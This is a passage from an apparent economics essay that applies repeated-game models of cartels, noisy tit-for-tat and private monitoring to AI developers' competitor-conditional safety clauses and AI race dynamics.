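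Green and Porter add that the most profitable cartel of this type restricts output less than a monopoly would. The firms accept lower profits in normal periods because this reduces the temptation to cheat, which allows shorter or rarer price wars. Two developers could make a similar trade. Suppose a lighter set of safeguards is worth 0.9 per round to each developer instead of 1, but halves the gain from relaxing alone to 0.25. At p = 0.2 the phase then needs only two rounds, V rises from 6.2 to 6.7, and the relaxed share drops to 29 per cent. Unreliable signals can therefore lead developers to settle for weaker safeguards even in normal periods. Whether the public gains depends on how much less protection the lighter set provides.

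### Why the developers cannot simply forgive

Once a phase of relaxed safeguards has begun, both developers know that neither of them lapsed, and both would gain by restoring their safeguards at once. With false alarms at 20 per cent, a developer facing four rounds of relaxation can expect a payoff of 4.1 instead of 6.2.

If they expect to do this every time, however, T is effectively zero. The right-hand side of the incentive condition is then also zero, so any positive g makes it worthwhile to relax safeguards, and bad signals would soon reflect real relaxation. The developers have some room for leniency, because a four-round phase is slightly longer than deterrence requires. They could ignore nearly one bad signal in five, provided that a random draw decided which ones and neither developer could predict the result.

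Both sides are tempted to forgive because a relaxation phase hurts them both. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (2006) describes a class of equilibria that avoid this problem. In these equilibria, play remains efficient whatever has happened so far, so one player can do better only if another does worse. The players therefore never all prefer to switch to a different equilibrium, and at least one always has a reason to hold the others to the plan.

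Forgiving a rival because of new evidence does not weaken deterrence if the evidence never clears a guilty developer. Suppose an audit follows each bad signal and clears three out of four innocent developers but no guilty ones. The effective false-alarm rate drops from 0.2 to 0.05 while q stays at 0.5. The phase can then last two rounds instead of four, and the relaxed share falls from 44 to 9 per cent. Asking a rival about its safeguards before invoking a clause could have some of the same effect, but only if the rival has to prove its answer, since guilty developers can also deny a lapse.

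### Reacting only to the strongest signals

Green and Porter assumed that a price war means ordinary competition for a fixed time. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti dropped this assumption in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986) and looked for the best arrangement in which all firms behave alike. Their method, which they generalised in 1990, splits an equilibrium into the players' current actions and the future value they can expect after each possible signal. Each future value must also come from an equilibrium, because otherwise nobody would believe in it.

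They found that the firms need only two such values, the best and the worst available. After each signal, the firms either continue with the best equilibrium or switch to the worst. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) quotes David Pearce's explanation that a milder punishment has to follow a wider range of signals, and that the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad.

Applied to safeguards, this favours reacting rarely and only to strong evidence. Suppose the 20 per cent false-alarm rate combines a 19 per cent chance of a weak signal, such as a thin system card, with a 1 per cent chance of a strong one, such as the safeguards themselves failing an evaluator's test. After a real lapse, the chance of a weak signal is 30 per cent and that of a strong one is 20 per cent. If the developers react to both kinds, safeguards are relaxed 44 per cent of the time, as shown in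 the table. If they react only to strong signals, they miss four lapses in five, but a phase of four rounds still deters both of them, V rises from 6.2 to 9.7, and safeguards are relaxed only 4 per cent of the time. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation therefore has a sound basis in theory, even when the aim is deterrence.

The search for the worst equilibrium is less helpful for AI. In Green and Porter's market, firms can make a price war harsher than ordinary competition by producing more than the competitive amount. As Bagwell and Wolinsky explain, a very low price in such a war confirms that the firms are carrying out the punishment and allows them to return to the cartel. For the developers, no outcome is worse than mutual relaxation, because each can guarantee itself at least 0 by relaxing, so they can make the punishment harsher only by making it longer.

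Bagwell and Wolinsky also show that a permanent price war is always among the best arrangements for the firms if it follows bad signals rarely enough. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, relaxing safeguards for two rounds after 69 per cent of bad signals is worth 9.4 to developers, the same as relaxing them permanently after 13 per cent. The public would care which one developers used. Safeguards are down about 6 per cent of the time under the temporary phases, but the permanent phase removes them for good after about 150 rounds on average. Developers discount that distant loss, but the people exposed to it may not.

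### Reviewing several releases together

A longer detection lag always makes cooperation harder under perfect monitoring, but it can make cooperation easier under imperfect monitoring. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of lowering the interest rate (raising the discount factor), letting players change their actions more often, and reporting accumulated information sooner. All three have the same effect under perfect monitoring. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but faster action and faster reporting both harm it when the interest rate is already low.

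An example with more patient developers shows how this can happen. Let δ = 0.95, with p = 0.2, q = 0.5 and g = 0.5 as before. If the developers react after each round, each relaxed phase must last three rounds. V is then about 13 out of a possible 20, and safeguards are relaxed 38 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that an evaluator keeps its results secret for two rounds and publishes them together, and the developers relax only if both are bad. The probability of two false alarms in a row is only 4 per cent. The phase must last 16 rounds to deter a single lapse, but it occurs so rarely that V rises to 16.6 and safeguards are relaxed only 24 per cent of the time.

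The results must stay secret so that each round might be the deciding one. If B learned after one round that the result was good, it would know that the two results could not both be bad, and it could relax in the next round without risk.

The gain requires patient developers, and at δ = 0.9 this two-round review fails because even a permanent relaxation phase would not deter a lapse. A more serious objection for AI is that the model leaves out the harm an unsafe release can do while a real lapse goes unnoticed. An evaluator could inform a regulator at once and publish the results for rivals later. Developers could also decide on their own to respond to a rival's record over a year instead of to individual releases, although without secrecy they would lose part of the benefit.

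### Signals that identify the developer at fault

In all these arrangements, players who comply are punished along with those who deviate. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed when this is unnecessary. Their main condition is that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public signals as a deviation by the other, so the signals can be used to tell the two apart. If this holds and the players are patient enough, they can achieve almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, including outcomes close to full cooperation. Bagwell and Wolinsky conclude that price wars then play an insignificant part in the best equilibria.

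The signals must also reveal a change in any single player's conduct, which *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005) distinguishes from telling players apart. Both requirements allow for errors, but telling A from B requires that their lapses shift the probabilities of the signals in different ways. A single verdict on the whole industry cannot distinguish two developers in symmetrical positions. According to *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), most games meet the condition if there are enough possible public outcomes relative to the players' options. Separate verdicts on A and B provide more outcomes than a single verdict.

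Payments between developers are the simplest example of what identification makes possible. Suppose there is a separate signal about each developer, with the same error rates as before (p = 0.2 and q = 0.5), and each developer pays the other a sum f whenever the signal about it is bad. Lapsing raises the chance of having to pay by 0.3, so setting f to 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, removes the temptation to lapse. Innocent developers still pay after false alarms, but the payments cancel out on average, so V stays at 10 and neither developer ever relaxes its safeguards.

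If the payments went to a public authority instead, each developer would lose 0.33 per round and V would be about 6.7, slightly more than the 6.2 it gets with four-round phases of mutual relaxation. The public would also have its safeguards all the time.

In Fudenberg and his colleagues' scheme, players can move future profits from the suspect to the others without paying each other money. For example, the suspected developer could postpone its next launch while its rival goes ahead. Someone then gains in each phase, so the players are less tempted to agree to forgive the suspect. However, such a scheme would need close coordination between competitors and would raise the competition-law doubts that already surround cooperation between labs. The theorem also shows only what is possible, since mutual relaxation remains an equilibrium.

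### How well the analogy fits

Green and Porter's model requires an industry that is stable over time, where firms choose only their output, everything except each firm's own production is public, and the signal reflects conduct imperfectly. AI clearly meets the last condition. Developers are also tempted to relax safeguards if g is positive, and in a relaxation phase they are in the same position as firms in a price war, because a developer that restored safeguards alone would lose ℓ.

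The model's assumption of stability fits AI development least well. Its firms face the same costs and the same distribution of demand in every period, so they can learn what to expect from each other. Each generation of AI models brings new capabilities, safeguards and evaluation methods. A new AI model that greatly increases the commercial advantage of lax safeguards raises g and, as in the example, doubling g can end cooperation altogether. Because p, q and g keep changing, nobody could work out the right length of a relaxation phase from past experience.

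**An AI release identifies its developer.** A market price depends on the output of all firms, so the members of Green and Porter's cartel could not punish one firm alone, even if they suspected it. In *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002) give the modern example of procurement auctions in which firms learn the winning bid but not the winner. They note that punishments must then fall on all firms alike. AI releases are not anonymous in this way, which brings them closer to the case studied by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin.

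Competitor-conditional clauses make little use of this advantage. If A lowers its own safeguards because of B's release, it competes harder against both B and developer C, which did nothing wrong, and exposes the public to more risk. A could instead target B by publishing its evidence, reporting B to a regulator or refusing to share security information with it. The firms in Green and Porter's model had no such options. These alternatives weaken any argument that mutual relaxation is harmful but necessary for AI developers.

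**The clause allows a developer to respond but does not commit it to responding.** In the cartel, every firm knows that a price below the trigger will start a price war. OpenAI only says that it may adjust its requirements. Suppose both developers respond to the same half of all bad signals. With false alarms at 5 per cent, the phase must then last three rounds instead of two to deter a lapse. If rivals think a response is unlikely, or have never read the clause, the clause deters them even less. Green and Porter thought it natural to assume that their firms had an explicit agreement, because the firms have to coordinate so closely. AI developers write their policies separately and have not agreed on a trigger or a response.

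Rivals might also accept the response as legitimate and not retaliate. Athey and colleagues study firms whose costs vary from period to period and are known only to themselves. If the firms are patient, the best symmetric arrangement is often a single fixed price with no price wars, because firms would have a reason to misreport their costs if prices depended on them. Less patient firms may allow a firm with unusually low costs to cut its price without retaliation. OpenAI's public acknowledgement could similarly help avoid retaliation by making clear that a relaxation is a response to one particular lapse. But rivals would have to believe this explanation, and none has agreed to tolerate such steps.

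**The clause sets no end date.** Both firms in the cartel know when the price war will end, so they return to high prices together. Without an end date, the phase of relaxed safeguards may never end. In the example, this would reduce V from 9.2 to 6.9 at p = 0.05, and from 6.2 to 3.6 at p = 0.2. The developers would have an average of 20 or 5 rounds of intact safeguards, respectively, before losing them for good. A developer that wanted to end the phase would have to restore its safeguards and hope that its rival followed, losing ℓ in every round that the rival did not. A published expiry date would easily solve this problem, since both could plan to return in the same round.

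The clause may not be meant to deter. OpenAI's argument about marginal risk would apply even if the rival would never change its behaviour. In Green and Porter's model, firms accept losses after false alarms because those losses prevent cheating. That defence of price wars doesn't apply if the clause has no influence on rivals, because a false alarm then weakens safeguards for no benefit.

OpenAI's clause also requires different evidence. Green and Porter's firms start a price war even though they know that nobody cheated, whereas OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has confirmed that a rival fell short. If deterrence worked perfectly in equilibrium, no rival would ever fall short, so an honest developer would have to conclude that every bad signal was a false alarm and could never invoke the clause. Its rivals could work this out and would have no reason to fear the clause. The clause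 can therefore deter rivals only if some lapses do occur, for instance because a rival is careless or in financial trouble, or if the developer holding the clause is willing to act on weaker evidence than its policy requires.

Finally, the model depends on both developers seeing the same signal, which is how they know when a phase has started and when it will end. Under private monitoring, they lack that shared knowledge.

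## How one false alarm can spread among developers

AI developers mostly judge each other's releases for themselves, so one developer's misreading can set off a chain of responses nobody intended.

### Copying the rival's last move

Tit-for-tat is a simple rule for such responses. A developer that uses it keeps its safeguards in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. The rule became famous by winning computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Herrera and Kydd (2023) point out in *Don't Look Back in Anger* that Axelrod at first assumed each player knew exactly what the other had done.

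Suppose A and B both follow tit-for-tat, and A misreads B once, in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | keeps | keeps | relaxes | keeps | relaxes |
| **B** | keeps | keeps (A sees "relaxes") | keeps | relaxes | keeps |

In round 3, A relaxes its safeguards because it mistakenly believes B did. In round 4, B copies A's relaxation, while A restores its safeguards because B kept its own in round 3. The two then take turns relaxing until another error occurs. If A misreads B again in round 5, both relax in round 6 and keep copying each other's relaxation from then on.

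If each developer reads the other once per round, 5 per cent of readings of a compliant rival are false alarms, and neither developer ever misses a real relaxation, the first false alarm comes after about 10 rounds on average. The developers then take turns relaxing their safeguards. Because only one of them has safeguards in place for the other to misread at any time, the next false alarm takes about another 20 rounds on average. After about 30 rounds on average, both have relaxed their safeguards permanently, although each relaxed only when it believed the other had.

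Misses can end the sequence. If A overlooks B's relaxation, A keeps its safeguards, and B copies that too. With a false-alarm rate p and a probability q of detecting a relaxation, each developer keeps its safeguards in the long run in a share of rounds equal to

(1−q) / (1−q+p).

With p at 5 per cent, the share is 91 per cent if signals miss half of all relaxations, but only 17 per cent if they miss one in a hundred. Better detection therefore makes tit-for-tat worse unless false alarms also become rarer. However, poor detection makes secret relaxation more tempting.

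If false alarms and misses are equally likely, the formula gives a long-run value of one half, however rare they are. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even when noise is arbitrarily low. Rarer errors only postpone the decline. With an error rate of 1 per cent in each direction, the chance that a developer is keeping its safeguards is 75 per cent after 35 rounds and 57 per cent after 100. Developers that make about four major releases a year would take almost nine years to reach 35 rounds, so the error rate matters more for them than the long-run result.

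OpenAI's clause reacts more slowly than tit-for-tat because it requires rigorous confirmation, but unlike tit-for-tat, it has no rule for restoring safeguards.

### Generosity and contrition

A generous developer ignores some bad signals at random, which breaks the chain of copying. According to Molander, a player can be unconditionally generous to some extent without letting the other side exploit it. Suppose both developers ignore a fraction k of bad signals, with a false alarm rate p of 5 per cent and no misses. In the long run, each then keeps its safeguards in a share k/(k + p(1−k)) of rounds. Ignoring one bad signal in ten raises this share from zero to 69 per cent.

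The cost is weaker deterrence. If B relaxes for one round, it gains g, and the chance that A keeps its safeguards in the next round falls by (1−p)(1−k). To simplify the calculation, let ℓ equal g, so that B gains 1+g from A's safeguards whatever B does itself. B then has no reason to relax as long as

g ≤ δ(1−p)(1−k)(1+g).

The table shows the largest k that satisfies this condition when δ = 0.9, and how often safeguards stay in place if both developers use that k.

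| Gain from relaxing alone, g | Largest share of bad signals a developer can ignore | Share of rounds with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 97% |
| 1 | 41.5% | 93% |
| 2 | 22.0% | 85% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 58% |

If A ignored more than 61 per cent of bad signals when g = 0.5, B would do best to relax in every round. Generosity works well when the temptation to relax is moderate. But when a developer can earn five times as much by relaxing alone as by cooperating (g = 4), it can safely ignore so few bad signals that false alarms still keep its safeguards relaxed more than 40 per cent of the time.

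If a developer is lenient according to a fixed rule, such as responding only to two bad signals in a row, its rival can relax its safeguards every other round without provoking a response. Herrera and Kydd demonstrated this kind of exploitation in a computer tournament. Each player got 5 points for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a player that defected alone got 6 and its victim got 1. Players carried out one move in ten incorrectly and misread one cooperative move in ten as a defection. A strategy that alternated between cooperating and defecting scored 4.28 against the two-in-a-row rule, while players using that rule scored only 3.53 against each other. But Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that people who did not retaliate at the first defection did well in noisy laboratory games where cooperation was sustainable.

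Contrition is a different repair, in which a player accepts punishment for its own mistakes. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes a contrite version of tit-for-tat that tracks each player's "standing". Players start in good standing and lose it if they defect without provocation. A player in good standing may defect against one in bad standing and remain in good standing, and the offender regains good standing by cooperating.

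Suppose B's misuse filter fails without B's knowledge. A sees the lapse and relaxes its own safeguards for one round. B has since discovered the fault, so it repairs the filter and does not relax its safeguards in response to A. Both developers have their safeguards in place again in the next round. OpenAI found a mistake of this kind, which a company can recognise as its own, when it discovered that its monitoring had not covered all training runs. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that contrition like B's restores cooperation even faster than generosity after such errors, provided the other players have also adapted to noise.

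Contrition does not help if A has misread B. B knows it kept its safeguards, so it considers itself in good standing and sees A's relaxation as unprovoked, while A thinks it was responding to a lapse. Each waits for the other to make amends, and the two take turns relaxing as they did under ordinary tit-for-tat. Boerlijst and colleagues therefore conclude that contrite tit-for-tat withstands mistakes in carrying out a move but not in perceiving one. In Herrera and Kydd's tournament, contrite players scored 2.17 against each other, barely more than the 2 points for constant mutual defection.

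Herrera and Kydd propose a strategy that does not depend on who was to blame. It usually retaliates when the other player exploits it, but returns to cooperation after two rounds of mutual punishment, or if it had exploited the other player in the round before. In the example above, A relaxed alone in round 3 and B did so in round 4, so both would keep their safeguards in round 5, and the false alarm would disrupt cooperation for two rounds. This strategy scored 3.89 against itself, the highest such score of the nine strategies, and was the most common by the end of an evolutionary simulation at the same error rates. Its forgiveness also made it easier to exploit, as a player that always defected scored 3.18 against it, compared with 2.03 against the two-in-a-row rule.

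Under another rule, called Pavlov, a developer cooperates whenever both players appeared to make the same move in the previous round. After A's false alarm in round 2, A relaxes in round 3, both relax in round 4, and both restore their safeguards in round 5. But against a rival that always relaxes, a developer using Pavlov restores its safeguards every second round, so the rival earns an average of (1+g)/2 per round. This is more than the rival would get from cooperation if g exceeds 1.

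Governments have sometimes resumed cooperating without agreeing who was at fault. Herrera and Kydd describe how China and the United States punished each other after the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989, then cooperated again while still disagreeing about what had caused the protests and whether the Chinese response was legitimate. Two developers could likewise agree on a date for restoring their safeguards without settling whether B's release had been unsafe.

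### Staying ahead of an underestimated rival

Developers can relax safeguards partly, so a cascade can also proceed in small steps. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival may not prevent this, because the company can only compare its safeguards with what it believes the rival's are.

Suppose protection can be measured on one scale and both developers start at 10. They take turns adjusting their safeguards. Each underestimates the other's level by e, perhaps because rivals do not publish everything they do, and sets its own level m above that estimate. With m = 0.5 and e = 1, the first four moves are as follows.

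| Move | Developer | Rival's actual level | Level it believes its rival has | Level it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 2 | B | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 3 | A | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 4 | B | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8 |

Each developer believes it is half a point more protective than its rival when it is actually half a point less. The level falls by the error minus the margin (e − m) with every move and reaches zero after 20 moves. If e is no larger than m, neither developer finds a reason to go lower, and both stay at 10. A promise to be "more protective" therefore prevents this decline only if the margin is at least as large as the error. OpenAI's clause does not specify a margin, so an improvement too small to offset a misjudgement could satisfy it.

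Safeguards can fall even when errors are unbiased. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be one point too low or one point too high, and the developers use the rule only to lower their safeguards. A low estimate then leads to a reduction, and a high one changes nothing. After the first reduction, the lower of the two levels still falls by half a point every three moves on average, a third of the previous speed.

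The result is very different if developers also have to raise their safeguards when a rival appears to have improved. With the same unbiased errors and a maximum level of 10, safeguards would average about 9.4. OpenAI's clause would have this effect only if the company regularly reassessed the rival, which it has not committed to do.

A wide margin is a form of generosity. Herrera and Kydd cite work by Jonathan Bendor and colleagues on a game in which players choose how much to cooperate and cannot see each other's choices directly. In that game, a strategy that gave somewhat more than it received did quite well. However, *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* finds that a population of generous players always remains vulnerable to uncooperative ones, even though generous players earn the highest possible payoff with one another. A developer with a wide margin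 is similarly at a disadvantage against a rival that lowers its safeguards on purpose.

A fixed minimum level of safeguards would stop the gradual decline whatever the developers believed about each other. OpenAI's condition on overall risk could provide that minimum if it applied to the sum of all reductions, since each reduction is small and could meet the condition if judged alone.

A published minimum would also make departures easier to recognise. Herrera and Kydd give the example of an arms-control agreement that limits each side to 1,000 warheads. The other side may accept an increase from 990 to 1,000 but would not accept one from 1,000 to 1,010, although the two increases are strategically almost the same. Developers that adjust their safeguards relative to each other have no equivalent agreed limit, so B may not notice that it has relaxed its safeguards past a point that matters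 to A.

### More developers, more readings

So far, only two developers have been judging each other. With six, each judges five rivals, which makes 30 readings per period if everyone releases one model. Suppose every developer keeps its safeguards and each reading has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a period is then

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 per cent.

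If the six developers relied on one shared assessment of each release, there would be only six readings, and the chance of a false alarm would drop to about 6 per cent. With two periods a year, the average wait for the first false alarm would be about eight and a half years instead of two.

Sharing assessments does not reduce the average number of false beliefs developers hold about each other, which stays at 0.3 per period, because one wrong shared assessment misleads five of them at once. Sharing does help if a single relaxation is enough to start a cascade, because it leaves fewer occasions for one to start. It also lets the accused developer see what its rivals have read and correct it before they act. If the developer does not correct it, the shared error may cause five developers to relax their safeguards together.

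A false alarm is also more likely to spread when there are more developers. Once A has wrongly relaxed its safeguards in response to B's release, the relaxation is real and the others may detect it. Suppose each rival has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, and relaxes its own safeguards if it does. The chance that at least one rival follows A is then 50 per cent with one rival and 97 per cent with five. In any period, the chance that a false alarm occurs and leads at least one other developer to relax is about 1 per cent for two developers and 25 per cent for six.

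But having that many developers could also protect against false alarms if they shared the signals they received. Suppose nobody may respond to a release unless at least two of the developer's five rivals have independently received a bad signal about it. The chance of a false alarm in a given period drops to 0.6 per cent. If each rival detects half of all real lapses, the group still catches 81 per cent of them. These figures assume honest reports and independent errors, and the errors are unlikely to be independent if all five rivals rely on the same system card.

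### Not knowing what the rival saw

Under private monitoring, a developer does not know whether its rival has had a false alarm. Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, explains that firms in this position share no knowledge of each other's behaviour and so cannot coordinate a switch to punishment. Developers have the same difficulty ending a relaxation phase, since they may disagree about whether one has begun.

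Generosity is one solution. If A's generosity is exactly at the limits in the earlier table, B gets the same payoff from keeping its safeguards as from relaxing them, whatever it has seen and whatever it thinks A has seen. B is therefore willing to follow the generous rule itself, and the same applies to A. Boerlijst and colleagues call strategies that fix the other player's payoff in this way equalisers and show that two players who use them are in equilibrium. But neither player has a positive reason to follow the rule. If A misjudges g or the error rate, B may prefer to relax its safeguards in every round, or to keep them in every round whatever A does.

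Very clear evidence also reduces the problem. In Kosenok's model, each of two firms sees its own price, which differs from the expected price by a random amount within fixed limits. A price outside those limits proves that the other firm overproduced. The firm that sees such a price raises its own output, so the other firm learns that its breach was detected, and both then compete permanently. If the limits are narrow enough, the firms can maintain the full cartel price with the same patience as under perfect monitoring, a discount factor of at least 9/17.

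Proof that an AI developer has relaxed its safeguards would have to be something that never happens when safeguards are working. A publicly available model that answered every question on a standard test of pathogen knowledge might be such proof. A borrowed account or two vague sentences about monitoring would be too weak, because either could occur even when a developer is careful.

Without such proof, developers could tell each other what they have seen. Gerlach's *Stochastic Market Sharing, Partial Communication and Collusion* summarises why economists expected this to help. Public messages give all players a shared history on which they can base their later conduct. The difficulty is giving players a reason to tell the truth. If A gains whenever it reports a bad signal about B, other developers will soon ignore its reports.

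Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have observed because their reports don't affect their own future profits. Suppose A reports a bad signal about B, and B responds by postponing a launch in a market where only B and developer C compete. C gains what B loses and A gets nothing, so A has no reason to lie. This basic argument needs at least three players. With only two, whatever B gives up either goes to A, which then has an incentive to accuse B, or is lost to both. The group must also be able to use the signals to tell one player's lapse from another's.

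In *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Compte (1998) studied players who keep their observations secret for several periods and then publish them together. This makes deterring lapses less wasteful, for the same reason as the two-round review in the previous section. Compte showed that three or more sufficiently patient players can achieve practically any outcome that is better for each of them than permanent non-cooperation, and that two can almost always come close to full efficiency. As in that review, players must not be able to work out the result early, so a player's own signals must reveal essentially nothing about what the others have seen. Developers that all read the same system cards do not meet this requirement.

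Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna assumed the opposite, that signals are correlated. In 2016 they studied firms that can cut prices secretly, as in Stigler's account, but can also communicate. The firms' sales tend to rise and fall together when they charge similar prices, and less so when one undercuts the others. A firm learns little from its own sales alone, but the firms can detect cheating by reporting their sales and comparing them. A cheat cannot easily hide the difference because it does not know what its rival is about to report. Their 2019 paper, *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, extended the analysis to a general class of games and identified conditions under which players can come close to full efficiency with communication but not without it.

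Awaya's *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) contains a numerical example that can be applied to safeguards. Suppose each developer gets a wave of suspicious requests once every five months on average, whatever either of them does. If both keep their safeguards, attackers nearly always try both developers, so a wave reaches only one of them about once in 100 months. If either relaxes its safeguards, this happens about once in 10 months. With g = ℓ = 1 and an interest rate of 5 per cent a month, the developers cannot cooperate at all without communication, because neither learns anything about the other's safeguards from its own waves.

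Suppose the developers now announce simultaneously whether they have had a wave, and treat any disagreement as a bad signal. If they can adjust their safeguards very frequently, they can achieve an average payoff of about 0.89, compared with 1 under full cooperation. They do not need to verify each other's reports, because an honest report is the least likely to cause a disagreement. When one developer has had a wave, the chance that its rival had one too is 97.5 per cent if both kept their safeguards and 75 per cent if one relaxed them.

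The three approaches make different demands on developers.

| | What developers report | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **Kandori and Matsushima** | What each saw of the others | Three or more developers in the basic version; signals that identify who lapsed; a way to shift profits between rivals |
| **Compte** | Observations from several periods, published together | Signals that reveal almost nothing about what others saw; secrecy until publication |
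| **Awaya and Krishna** | What each observed in its own business | Signals that agree more often when everyone cooperates; simultaneous reports |

Sugaya (2011) proved that players under private monitoring can generally achieve the full range of cooperative outcomes without communicating, if each can receive enough different signals. This is consistent with Awaya's result, because Awaya holds the players' patience fixed, while Sugaya shows what becomes possible as patience increases. A developer that expects the race to end within a few years is closer to Awaya's case.

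OpenAI's clause requires communication too late to have these effects. The company must publicly acknowledge an adjustment, but in all three approaches players report their observations before anyone responds. Awaya and Krishna's approach would also require developers to exchange commercially sensitive information regularly, which competition law may not allow.

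## Models of AI competition in which rivals are seen late or not at all

Economists have recently built models of AI races in which each competitor has imperfect information about the other. In most of them, the information is late or missing but accurate when it arrives, so false alarms do not occur. These models are therefore more useful for explaining how delay and distrust keep a race going than for explaining how a misreading starts one.

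### Stopping a race when news travels slowly

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask why coordination is difficult when everyone wants it.

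In this model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. Better technology raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. While at least one firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time depends only on the more advanced firm. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built. A developer that stops is in much the same position as one that keeps its safeguards while its rival may relax its own.

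If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends once a little more progress would add less to a firm's profit, in percentage terms, than the hazard would take away, even if the rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and also prefer to stop, so no equilibrium goes further. Competition can still push the technology well past the point where a monopolist would have stopped.

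Now suppose the news that A has stopped takes a random time to reach B. B keeps advancing until it finds out. Meanwhile, A's profits shrink and the danger continues. If the average lag is long enough, each firm does better to keep racing as long as the other does, so there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh work out the limit for a constant hazard λ. A firm's profit grows at rate α from its own progress and falls at rate β from its rival's, and it discounts future profits at rate r. Endless racing is self-enforcing if the average lag is longer than

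(λ − α + β) / (rα).

With the paper's values of r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the limit is 15 time units, which is very long given that disaster strikes after one unit of racing on average. The firms tolerate such a lag because they value safety so highly. Per unit of current profit, a future in which both have stopped is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74. Even a small chance that the rival notices in time therefore makes stopping worthwhile. Firms that discount the future more heavily gain less from safety, so raising r to 0.5 lowers the limit to three units.

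When news travels faster than the limit in this example, every equilibrium race ends in finite time. But each firm would rather stop second, because the second firm keeps advancing after the first has stopped. The result is a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to stop first. This war is short when detection is fast, because the advantage of stopping second lasts only as long as the detection lag, while both firms lose from every moment of further racing. On average, the technology overshoots the point reached under perfect monitoring by an amount of the same order as the lag.

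When news travels slowly, endless racing is the worst equilibrium, but there may also be equilibria in which both firms stop in finite time, for example at a date they both expect. A long lag therefore makes endless racing possible but not inevitable, as long as each firm is sure that the other is rational.

### Doubts about the rival

Amodei's concern about enforcement also suggests that a rival might keep going no matter what anyone else does. Fudenberg and Koh have each firm assign a probability to its rival being rational in the model's sense, rather than a type that never stops. They call this probability perceived rationality, or trust.

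Rational firms can coordinate in two ways. They can stop together at a known date, or one can stop first and count on the other to follow when it finds out. If they plan to stop together, each is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. A firm that stops first takes the risk that its rival may follow too late or never.

With the parameters above and an average lag of two units, both firms race forever in every equilibrium if trust is below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17 per cent, a firm prefers to stop first if its rival is too likely to hold out, which limits how often two rational firms can race forever. At 50 per cent trust, they do so at most 4.4 per cent of the time.

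These thresholds are low because, in the example, disaster is close and safety is very valuable. They also describe only what happens when both firms are rational. At 50 per cent trust, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one firm is the type that never stops, in which case the race continues to disaster.

Faster detection helps coordination by shortening the time a firm is exposed after stopping first. But it also means a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation, so a plan to stop together can fail. The table shows both effects when trust is about 8 per cent.

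| Average detection lag | Can the firms stop together? | Does it pay to stop first? | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Yes | No | Stopping together or racing forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 units | No | No | Racing forever only |
| Less than 0.56 units | No | Yes | One firm can stop and a rational rival will follow |

Better monitoring that cuts the lag from three units to one would eliminate the only safe equilibrium. Cutting the lag further, to half a unit, would make safety possible again, but in a different way. If trust is below about 5 per cent, no improvement in monitoring helps, because stopping first is too risky even if a rational rival responds at once.

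This gives developers a reason not to judge a monitoring scheme by its speed alone. A competitor-conditional clause may also affect B's trust in A. If B suspects that A included the clause as an excuse to relax its safeguards, B will think A is more likely to relax them regardless of what B does.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic about verification between states racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It argues that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other also shows restraint, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Because a race would be so much worse for both sides than cooperation, verification could be far from perfect and still suffice. The low trust thresholds in Fudenberg and Koh's example support this reasoning when disaster threatens the competitors themselves. The argument is weaker for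 ordinary safeguards against misuse, because outsiders bear most of the harm and the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

*The Manhattan Trap* also relies on large data centres being easy to observe, but a developer can weaken a filter or its internal monitoring without building anything.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Developers can also slow down without stopping for good. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model this choice for two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

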